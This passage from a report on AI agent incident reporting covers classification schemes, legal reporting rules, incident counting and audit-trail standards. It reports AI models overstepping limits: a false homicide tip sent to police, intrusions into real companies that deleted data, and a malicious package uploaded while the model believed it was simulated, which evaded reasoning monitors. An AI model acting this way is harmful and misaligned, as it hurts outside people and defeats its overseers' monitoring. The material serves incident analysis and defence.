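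That schema also lacks commas between some values, which makes it invalid as printed, and its web addresses still contain the placeholder "tbd". An engineer could fix these errors in an hour or so. But two companies might fix them differently, and their reports might then be incompatible.

### The invented case under three schemes

Suppose that there was no attacker, that m.osei asked only for a general tidy-up, that the supplier had no right to the customer records, and that the company needed the deleted table. The incident could look like this in AIID, ETSI's container and the security taxonomy:

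| | AIID with its taxonomies | ETSI's container | Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost table: tangible. Loss of customers' privacy: intangible | Economic or property; human or fundamental rights | Loss of confidentiality and availability |
| Cause | A technical failure, marked as known or potential | "Direct cause" or "contributing factor", perhaps with "human error" | A root cause, but no attack to classify |
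| Responsible party | The company as alleged deployer; the agent's vendor as alleged developer | One optional field for developers and deployers together | No attacker |
| Number of incidents | One or two | Probably one | Probably none |

The counts differ because the schemes use different criteria. Under the OECD's definition, which ETSI uses, a "series of events" can be one incident, so the leak and the deletion could share a report. An AIID editor might also combine them, or might separate them because the leak harmed customers and the deletion harmed the company. The security taxonomy would probably exclude both because nobody acted maliciously, but it would include them if a hidden instruction had misled the agent.

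Agarwal and Nene's categories would lead to a different classification. Their examples put a data breach under "security breach" and a faulty AI decision under "AI mismanagement", so a company that allowed only one type per incident would have to file the leak and the deletion separately. The severity scale would help little, because it describes outages and degraded service, from brief slowdowns to nationwide failures.

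None of the three schemes in the table has a field for the person who gave the agent its task. ETSI's field for developers and deployers could list the company, the vendor and the supplier without showing what each did. A reader would have to rely on the free-text description to find out whether m.osei, the agent's configuration or the supplier was at fault.

### How consistently people apply the categories

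Even with one scheme, two people may classify the same incident differently. CSET developed its harm taxonomy partly to reduce this problem, and revised the definitions, examples and instructions as annotators used them. Paeth and colleagues report that the revisions reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms are especially difficult to classify because annotators often cannot tell whether the harm occurred or was only possible.

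Paeth and colleagues do not give a figure for the remaining disagreement. A useful figure would have to account for agreement by chance. Suppose two people label 100 incidents as tangible or intangible harm and agree on 80. If each uses each label half the time, they would agree on about 50 by guessing. Their agreement exceeds chance by 30 out of a possible 50, which gives a score of 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. Without such a test, a rise in one type of harm could simply reflect a change of annotators. The same applies to the software that now classifies AIID reports alongside people.

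### Why companies hold back reports

Companies have the best evidence about their own agents, but a detailed account of what went wrong could help someone sue them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) considers this a main reason why companies have not joined the network of shared databases that he hoped AIID would start. An incident report documents the harm that a claim for damages requires, and a plaintiff may be able to obtain internal reports through discovery, the process by which each party to a lawsuit gets evidence from the other.

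McGregor thinks the risk has grown because courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the labels "harm" or "incident".

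McGregor is not a neutral observer, because his organisation depends on incident reports, but evidence from other industries supports the argument. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. They also cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer documents if they fear litigation. For AI agents, this could leave investigators without the logs they need, even if the company later decided to report the incident.

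ETSI's container may add to this reluctance because it requires a location for supporting material. A company could satisfy the rule by linking to a short public statement, but investigators would learn little from it. The session's logs would be more useful, but they might contain customer data and evidence against the company.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the invented case, the company might require agents to get approval before deleting a table. This could prevent a repeat at the same company, but other companies would not learn from the incident unless someone shared it. For governments, he recommends starting with security incidents, because companies already cooperate on them and the politics are easier. A government that followed this advice would at first miss incidents in which an agent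 causes damage without an attacker.

### How to design a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US safety-critical fields, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They conclude that a single reporting system rarely succeeds at both learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them, so a government may need separate systems for the two purposes.

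Wei and Heim's main example of learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it on behalf of the US aviation regulator, removes details that identify the reporter and, with some exceptions, keeps the reports from being used for enforcement. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. They doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines did, because the developers compete intensely and are already reluctant to share technical details.

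Removing identifying details can also make it harder to combine evidence held by several organisations. If a central body deleted the A2A task ID along with the names, it could no longer match the company's report to the supplier's. It could avoid this by matching the reports before removing the identifiers.

Other choices affect which incidents come to light:

- **Near misses.** In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only serious harm would have lost most of the available lessons.
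- **Reporting thresholds.** Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.
- **Several sources.** One US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife gets 7% of its reports from air traffic staff. The same staff add information to another 7% that duplicate reports from elsewhere. A duplicate is therefore useful if the database can recognise it, and a source of inflated counts if it cannot.

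Separate reporting systems make reports harder to combine. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim contrast this with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which accepts many kinds of reports, from oil spills to railway accidents, and forwards each to the relevant agency. A similar office for AI could let a company report its agent's mistake before knowing the cause, without first deciding whether the mistake was a security incident.

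### What governments require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

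The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The latest permitted date depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

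The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider can meet the deadline while it is still matching records. But it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A company that used a high-risk system must report an incident first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 73 would probably not apply to the invented case, even if the leak breached customers' rights, because a coding agent that tidies a database is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The Act's timetable also affects whether Article 73 already binds a particular provider, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI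 Office.

The United States has taken a mostly voluntary approach at the federal level. McGregor notes that California's SB 53 requires reports of some critical safety incidents, and that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting. The ten practices in the three agencies' guidance on control incidents include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes developers' continuous exchange of safety information from the formal reports they send to a designated authority about particular incidents.

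The NIST workshop in May has not yet produced a common classification. NIST said its aims included exploring definitions and a taxonomy, and McGregor's slides listed common data fields among the open questions. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the event, which had more than 400 participants, but did not announce an agreed set of fields. It lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing, clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, and updates to NIST's cybersecurity response guidelines.

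### Which fields tools could fill

Software could complete part of an incident report from the records that tools already keep. How much it could do for ETSI's fields varies:

| Field | What tools could supply in the invented case | What a person would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Date (optional) | The day of the first alert | Whether the harm began earlier |
| Product and version (optional) | The coding agent's name and version, from an inventory | Whether to include the supplier's agent |
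| Several AI systems involved (optional) | The A2A task sent to the supplier | Whether the exchange contributed to the harm |
| Level of autonomy (optional) | Settings and logs showing when the agent needed approval | Whether anyone was really supervising it |
| Affected parties (optional) | The customer accounts in the exported file | Who else suffered harm |
| Relationship to the AI system (required) | The sequence of tool calls | Whether the agent was the direct cause |
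| Severity (required) | The number of records leaked or deleted | How serious the consequences were |
| Type of harm (required) | The kind of data involved | Whether the leak violated anyone's rights |

The fields that tools can fill most reliably, such as the date and product, are optional. Of the eight required fields, software could fairly easily fill in the format's version, the submitter's details and the link to supporting material. It could also draft the title and description for someone to check. The other three depend on judgements about cause and harm.

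A tool's own severity rating would be a poor substitute for that judgement. For example, a company that copied the Informational rating Defender gives in audit mode could report the loss of a customer database as trivial.

The company could put agent-77c0, conv-58 and task-9b2 in ETSI's optional field for additional information. But the field is free text, so another organisation's software could not determine which value identified the agent, which the conversation and which the task.

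## How unmatched records affect detection and counts of risk

Unmatched records can delay the discovery of an incident and distort the number of incidents a company reports. Published cases give only weak evidence that they cause delays. Agents caused harm that went unnoticed for weeks or months, but mainly because nobody had reviewed the relevant records or a search had left them out. The effect on counts follows from arithmetic and can be large.

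### Incidents with a published account of detection

#### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, a model sent police a false tip about a murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description.

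At least two records of this action existed. Anthropic had the text the model wrote, and the police website had the tip, with the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic discovered the action on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police had not known about it before then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

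Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened, and neither news account explains why discovery took so long. A shared identifier would not have helped during those 72 days, because nobody was trying to match the two records. Anthropic attributes the time between discovery and notification to its technical review.

#### Downloaded and deleted records

In a September assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents from cybersecurity tests. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

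Anthropic found this incident by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company under attack had not noticed, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before being told. Anthropic's summary does not date the attack or describe the company's logs, so it is unclear how long the loss went unnoticed or whether better matching of records could have revealed it sooner.

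The scan missed another incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

The intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months, although the transcripts existed throughout. Unlinked records may explain part of the delay. If Anthropic had linked every transcript to a log of its test's network connections, the first scan could have included the missing set. But that would have saved only the time between the first scan and August. The summary does not explain why nobody noticed the intrusion before the first scan.

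The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a clearer case of unlinked records slowing an investigation, because Hugging Face and OpenAI at first investigated it separately.

### NIST's findings on fragmented logs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), lists fragmented logging as a known barrier to monitoring. When the parts of an AI system run in different places, their logs are difficult to collect and combine. One paper cited in the report adds that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. A combined log might therefore show one agent waiting for an answer that another had already sent.

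The report draws on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks into themes. This is good evidence that practitioners find fragmented logs a problem, but the report has no measurements of how often fragmentation delays detection or how many incidents it hides.

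Rao and colleagues also describe obstacles to counting incidents. Identifiers for agents are not yet standardised or mature. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, which makes it harder to compare records across organisations. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a public count could rise simply because journalists became more interested in AI.

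### How many incidents three tools have reported

Suppose a company's data-leakage tool reports 40 incidents in one month, its destructive-action tool reports 30, and its agent-traffic tool reports 20. Even if every report is genuine and each tool has removed its own duplicates, the company cannot add the figures to get the total number of incidents, because two tools may have reported the same one.

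The number of different incidents lies between 40 and 90. It is 40 if the data-leakage tool also reported everything the others did, and 90 if no two tools reported the same incident. With a range this wide, the company may not be able to tell whether incidents rose or fell. If every tool reported 50% more incidents the next month, the new range would be 60 to 135, but the actual number could still have fallen from 90 to 60.

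Matching records narrows the range. If the company finds that the data-leakage and destructive-action tools have 12 incidents in common, those two tools reported 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12). With the third tool's 20, the total lies between 58 and 78. An exact figure requires every overlap:

| Reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three tools' reports | 90 |
| Shared by the data-leakage and destructive-action tools | 12 |
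| Shared by the data-leakage and agent-traffic tools | 8 |
| Shared by the destructive-action and agent-traffic tools | 5 |
| Shared by all three tools | 3 |
| Different incidents | 68 |

Subtracting the three pairwise overlaps from 90 gives 65. But this total leaves out the 3 incidents that all three tools reported, because each was counted three times and subtracted three times, so the company has to add those 3 back.

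Each missed link between two reports can add an incident to this total, and each wrong merge can remove one. The company also needs a rule for what counts as one incident.

### Estimating the incidents that no tool reported

The true number of incidents could exceed 90, because some may have escaped all three tools. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate the total from the overlap between two samples.

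A biologist might catch 40 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 12 of the next 30 fish caught have marks, about 40% of the fish in the lake are probably marked. The 40 marked fish are then about 40% of the population, which gives a total of 100. The formula multiplies the two samples and divides by the overlap:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

For the company, the data-leakage tool's 40 incidents are the first sample and the destructive-action tool's 30 are the second. Together the tools reported 58 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 42.

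The estimate is very sensitive to matching. If the company recognised only six of the 12 shared incidents, its estimate would double from 100 to 200 (40 × 30 ÷ 6). The same mistake would raise the count of reported incidents only from 58 to 64. Wrongly merging separate incidents lowers the estimate. If three wrong merges raised the overlap from 12 to 15, the estimate would fall to 80.

Even if every record were matched correctly, chance would still make the estimate uncertain. A standard correction for small samples gives about 97 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129. A company that published "100 incidents" without that range would overstate how precisely it knows the total.

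#### Why specialised tools give the wrong total

The formula assumes that the tools detect incidents independently, so one tool is no more or less likely to catch an incident if the other has caught it. It also assumes that both tools cover the same period and that at least one of them is equally likely to detect every incident.

Specialised tools break these assumptions by design. Suppose 100 incidents really happen. The data-leakage tool catches 80% of those involving a leak, and the destructive-action tool catches half of those involving a deletion:

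| Kind of incident | True number | Data-leakage tool | Destructive-action tool | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak only | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion only | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Leak and deletion | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 25 | 4 |

The formula gives 48 × 25 ÷ 4 = 300, three times the true number. The overlap is small because the tools look for different things, but in the formula a small overlap implies that many incidents went undetected.

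The method works for the incidents that involve both a leak and a deletion, where it gives 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10. To use it this way, the company would have to investigate every leak for a deletion and every deletion for a leak, and it would still learn nothing about the other 90 incidents.

A shared blind spot has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. Suppose half of the 100 incidents involve agents that neither tool can monitor. Of the other 50, one tool catches 40, the second catches 25, and both catch 20. The estimate is 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50, which leaves out the 50 that neither tool can monitor. The estimate can also be too low if staff who receive an alert from one tool look for the same incident in another, because this increases the overlap.

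Anthropic saw how such a blind spot can arise when it checked whether several of its own monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to judge that the harm was not real. Any other monitor that trusted the model's reasoning could make the same mistake.

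A different set of classifiers, which block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three incidents. Anthropic's summary does not identify which two. If they were the same two that the reasoning monitors caught, capture-recapture would give a total of two (2 × 2 ÷ 2). If only one incident was in both pairs, it would give four (2 × 2 ÷ 1). Neither result matches the known total of three, though three incidents are far too few for a serious estimate.

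With three or more tools, statisticians can adjust for some kinds of dependence between the tools' detections. This requires more matching, because they need to know how many incidents each combination of tools caught. Different adjustments can also fit the same data but give different totals. Most companies would be safer reporting the number of known incidents and testing their tools with staged ones. If a tool caught 15 of 20 staged leaks, the company would have a direct estimate of the tool's detection rate for that kind of leak.

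### Why severity scores cannot be added

A company cannot avoid the counting problem by adding up severity scores to get a total for risk. This method fails even if every record has been matched correctly.

Tools score different things on different scales. A data-leakage tool might give a leak 8 out of 10 because of the number of customer records exposed, while a destructive-action tool gives a deletion 60 out of 100 because the command looked dangerous. The sum of 68 mostly reflects the second tool's longer scale. Converting both scores to a scale of 0 to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.6, but their total of 1.4 would rank this incident above a worse one that scored the maximum of 1 in a single tool. Buying another tool would also raise the company's total, even if its agents behaved the same.

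Labels such as Low, Medium and High also make agents hard to compare, because they rank alerts without showing how much more severe one level is than the next. Which agent looks more dangerous can therefore depend on the numbers assigned to the labels. Suppose one agent has four Medium alerts and another has two High ones. If Low, Medium and High count as 1, 2 and 3, the first agent scores 8 and the second 6. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the first scores 40 and the second 200.

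People can also disagree about how severe a single event is. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had "minimal real-world impact". The police, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, stressed "the seriousness" of an AI system presenting invented information as a witness's. Anthropic was comparing the tip with its models' earlier intrusions into other organisations' systems, while the police were concerned with the integrity of a murder investigation.

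It is better to match the records first and then have someone rate each incident once, on one scale. The company can also report consequences in their own units, such as customer records leaked, tables lost and hours needed to restore them. The tools' scores can still help analysts decide what to investigate first. To compare scores across tools, the company could check how often alerts with each score were confirmed as incidents. If 20% of one tool's High alerts and 2% of another's involved harm, analysts would know the two labels aren't equivalent.

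### Why a rate needs an agreed count of use

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has an unusually clear total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. An incident database might record all nine runs as one incident because they belonged to the same evaluation. The 21% applies only to that test, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

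The rate of unauthorised access calculated from Anthropic's searches depends heavily on the denominator. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 2 per 100,000. After discovering a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than 1 per 100 million, more than 2,000 times lower than the first rate.

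Both rates are calculated correctly, but the larger collection included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Only 9.2 million of its transcripts passed a first check for signs of internet access. The larger collection also included separate logs from sub-agents, so one session could contribute several transcripts. The smaller collection is more relevant to the risk of a cybersecurity test, although the first search of it was incomplete.

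Either rate would also be higher if the numerator counted runs instead of incidents. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs.

Changing the unit of use can even reverse a trend. Suppose a company has matched all its records and agreed on what counts as an incident:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 60 | 90 | +50% |
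| Agents | 12 | 12 | None |
| Sessions | 6,000 | 12,000 | +100% |
| Tool calls | 300,000 | 360,000 | +20% |
| Incidents per agent | 5 | 7.5 | +50% |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Incidents per 1,000 tool calls | 0.2 | 0.25 | +25% |

The risk per session fell while the risk per agent and per tool call rose, possibly because employees gave the agents more but shorter tasks. A manager deciding whether to give an agent another task would want the rate per session, while an engineer testing a safeguard that checks each tool call would want the rate per call. The rate of incidents per agent is useful mainly for finding deployments that need attention, because one agent may do a hundred times as much work as another.

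Sessions are a poor unit for counting risk if they vary greatly in length. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunities to cause harm than a two-minute task would. A company with both long and short sessions should report them separately or also count hours of activity.

Changes in monitoring can also look like changes in risk. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because staff found more transcripts, although the fourth incident had happened months earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier should reduce harmful incidents but could increase alerts. A company needs to count blocked attempts and completed actions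 separately to tell whether its agents are behaving better or its safeguards are catching more.

To calculate an incident rate, a company has to count incidents and sessions across the same set of agents. If it counts incidents from all its tools but counts sessions only at a gateway that many agents bypass, the rate will be too high. For example, if the gateway handles 2,000 of 10,000 sessions and the company has 20 incidents overall, it will report 10 incidents per 1,000 sessions when the true rate is 2.

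## Carrying one identifier through every record, and the case for separate tools

Companies would have far less matching to do if every tool recorded the same ID for an agent's session. Large web services already do something similar, called distributed tracing. An application creates an ID when a request arrives, and each program that works on the request logs the ID and passes it on.

### How a trace ID travels

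The World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises an HTTP header called "traceparent", which holds a version number, a trace ID, a parent ID and some flags. The trace ID stays the same throughout the request. Each program replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own operation.

Suppose the coding agent in the invented case starts trace c4f1 and sends the supplier a request with parent ID a1. The company's gateway forwards the request with the same trace ID but a new parent ID, b2. If the supplier's agent logs both c4f1 and b2, an investigator can connect the supplier's record to the gateway's, and the gateway's to the coding agent's.

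If a request arrives without a valid header, the program that receives it starts a new trace. A lost ID therefore produces two traces, each of which may look complete, and causes no error.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries the same values in the metadata of each request. The field names are fixed because traces would break if developers each chose their own. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby toolkit leaves the trace values untouched, so developers who want the ID recorded have to connect those values to a tracing system themselves.

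### Why a trace ID is not enough

A trace ID is a random number, and W3C forbids personal information in the header that carries it. The ID can show that a deletion and a request belong together, but another record has to show that m.osei made the request and what the agent had permission to do. A trace may also cover only part of a session, because the application might start a new one if m.osei sent the agent a second message.

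*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what an investigator needs besides the calls themselves: who started the work and with what permissions, which agent delegated to which, who accessed what data, and which results the agents combined. *SARC* (2026) warns that a lead agent can lose these details when it summarises a sub-agent's work. A log entry that reads "the agent decided X" does not show whether the sub-agent made the decision or followed an instruction.

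*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

### An audit trail with four types of record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to join these facts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Kühlewind and Birkholz published the first version in May as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* and replaced it in September with a version that expires on 11 March 2027.

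The draft has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain a user's requests and approvals, the agent's answers and conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as a database.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, what it covered and when it expires.
- **Authorisation transition records** show changes in permission, such as an approval or a revocation.

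The user's software, the agents and the outside services each keep their own records. A shared "audit context" links these records. It contains a trace ID, the ID of the preceding event, and the chain of people and agents behind the request, and it could travel in HTTP headers or inside an access token.

In the invented case, the records might look like this, all with the trace ID c4f1:

| Event | Type | Preceding event | Recorder | Content |
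|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Interaction | None | Chat application | m.osei asks agent-77c0 to tidy the customer database |
| auth-1 | Authorisation transition | int-1 | Identity system | agent-77c0 may read and change the database until 18:00 |
| act-1 | Action | int-1 | Database | agent-77c0 reads customer records for m.osei |
| del-1 | Delegation | act-1 | Coding agent | agent-77c0 asks the supplier's agent to find duplicate names |
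| act-2 | Action | del-1 | Supplier's service | The supplier's agent receives customers_export.csv |
| act-3 | Action | int-1 | Database | agent-77c0 deletes customers_old for m.osei |

One search for c4f1 would find all six. The investigator could see that m.osei's request led to the deletion, that the agent had permission to carry it out, and that nobody approved it separately. The investigator would still have to judge whether "tidy" covered deleting a table. The delegation record would help with the leak, because finding duplicate names does not require customers' account numbers.

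The leak alert might still lack the trace ID, because the data-leakage tool inspects a file on the laptop, and a file has no HTTP header to carry the ID. The coding agent's software would have to pass the ID to the tool, or the laptop would need labels that follow files, as AgentLoupe's do.

The draft is also unclear about who writes action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, while another has tools and services record each request as they observe it. For a deletion, the database's own record would be better evidence than the agent's, since the agent could report that the deletion succeeded when it had failed.

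#### Records from the supplier

Kühlewind and Birkholz want each record of a handover between organisations to make sense without access to the other side's systems. The company would therefore keep del-1 even if the supplier shared nothing. The September version also lets each agent have its own store of audit records and send copies, over their existing connection, to the store of the agent it is working with. The company could then receive act-2 without searching the supplier's logs, but relying on the supplier's account would require more trust than relying on one held by an independent party.

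*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a possible dispute between two organisations over whether one authorised the other's agent to act. A neutral party needs to verify the records without trusting either organisation. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two optional protections. Attestation provides evidence of what software produced a record and how that software was configured. A transparency log is an append-only list, which makes it hard to deny later that a record existed. Neither guarantees that the record was true when it was made.

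#### Status

The draft has no formal standing in the IETF. In July the IETF declined Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), which requested a session on forming a working group. The field names in the draft's examples are placeholders, and most of the detailed formats are still only listed as possible future work. The draft covers only investigations after the event, so it would not have stopped the deletion.

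### Finding where a failure began

Complete records do not settle who was at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Their records would preserve the evidence, but Kühlewind and Birkholz have no rule for deciding which agent caused the mistake.

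A July draft, *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), separates the event that caused a failure from those that passed it on, exposed it or ended the task. If the airline's agent booked exactly what the agency's agent requested, the failure probably began with the agency's agent. If the airline's agent ignored a valid request for an economy ticket, the airline's agent is responsible.

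The two drafts overlap, but neither could replace the other. Pei requires a session ID that stays the same for the whole task but only recommends a trace ID, which suits agents whose work spans several traces. However, the event format has no dedicated field for the permissions in force, so its records would be weaker evidence of whether the coding agent was allowed to delete the table.

Pei also says that when a system samples records, it should keep a session's delegations, failed checks and recovery attempts if it keeps any event from that session. The system can wait until something goes wrong to decide whether to keep a session's records. This is less likely to miss rare deletions than choosing 1% of requests at the start.

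Other drafts compete with these two. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) uses a "correlation_id" for a session or conversation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a separate log format whose records are cryptographically chained to reveal tampering. A company whose tools followed different drafts would have to translate between identifiers again.

### Where the chain breaks

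#### Programs that lose the ID

The best measurements come from ordinary web services. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for TikTok, studied the services behind a large video platform. In July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59%) lost the trace context in at least one place. Typically, a program puts a task in a queue without its context, and another program later carries out the task under a new trace. The request still succeeds, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

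A record without a parent is weak evidence of a break in the trace. The researchers examined 1,088 calls that appeared to start a new trace and found that only 15.6% had lost their context. More than half either did not come from a user's request or were deliberately separate. Copying the context everywhere would create false links, because one batch of work may serve several requests.

The AI system Backstitch reruns the work to check whether a request causes the suspicious call, finds the faulty code, changes it and runs the test again. Over 112 days and 26,136 calls, the break rate fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. This is good evidence that a company can repair its own services. However, the company controlled all the code, which no company does once its agent contacts a supplier.

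Small failure rates compound along a chain. In the invented case, the ID has to pass from the chat application to the coding agent, then to the gateway, the supplier's agent and the supplier's database. If each of these four links independently preserves the ID 90% of the time, the ID survives the whole chain about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With ten links, it survives 35% of the time. If links broke at the platform's rates, the ID would survive all four about 41% of the time before the repairs and 70% afterwards.

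Real failures may not be independent, since one faulty library could break every link at once. If they aren't independent, the chance that all four links work could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. A broken chain can still be useful. If only the link to the supplier's database failed, the company could still connect m.osei's request to the supplier's agent.

Records can also be missing even when the ID stays intact. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, explain that Meta's traces omit parts of some requests by design, for example when a service reaches its limit on trace data.

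#### Forged IDs and older systems

Anyone who can send a request can put a copied trace ID in its header. A malicious agent could do this to make its actions look like part of m.osei's session. Pei therefore prohibits treating a trace ID from another organisation as proof of identity. Putting the audit context in a signed access token would make that context harder to alter, but an attacker could still use a stolen token.

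Older systems may have no place for the context. In a reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses cookies or API keys instead of the usual access tokens. The shared database account svc_sql presents the same problem.

#### Privacy and missing supplier records

An audit context that reaches the supplier could reveal who was involved in a job and roughly how large it was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of names with a meaningless ID at the company's boundary and keeping the key inside the company. The supplier could quote that ID in a dispute without learning that m.osei started the work.

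A company could also start a new trace at its boundary. This protects privacy but breaks the link between the two traces unless the company records both IDs. W3C permits this but asks tracing vendors to do it as little as possible. In a privacy review, Doty objected that the specification played down some risks and that it discouraged some protections or left them unspecified.

These drafts cannot force a supplier to keep records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the participants collude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. In the invented case, that operator is probably the company, which would need a contract to obtain the supplier's records.

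### Three other ways to join the records

#### One vendor's platform

A vendor that supplies all of a company's monitoring tools can have them all use the same ID and change them together. Shlomi Lavi argues for a unified layer in MSSP Alert's *Agent sprawl is the new tool sprawl for security teams*. He says an analyst who can't connect an alert across three systems will flag it, whereas an AI agent may close it. The danger is plausible, but the column does not measure how often this happens or whether a unified layer prevents it. Lavi is a product executive at Sola Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

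Buying from one vendor does not guarantee one identifier. Microsoft's logs use one label for an agent identity when an administrator creates it and another when it signs in. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its agent governance toolkit, needs explicit rules for correlating records across the toolkit's five components. A company's platform also doesn't cover a supplier's records unless the supplier uses it too.

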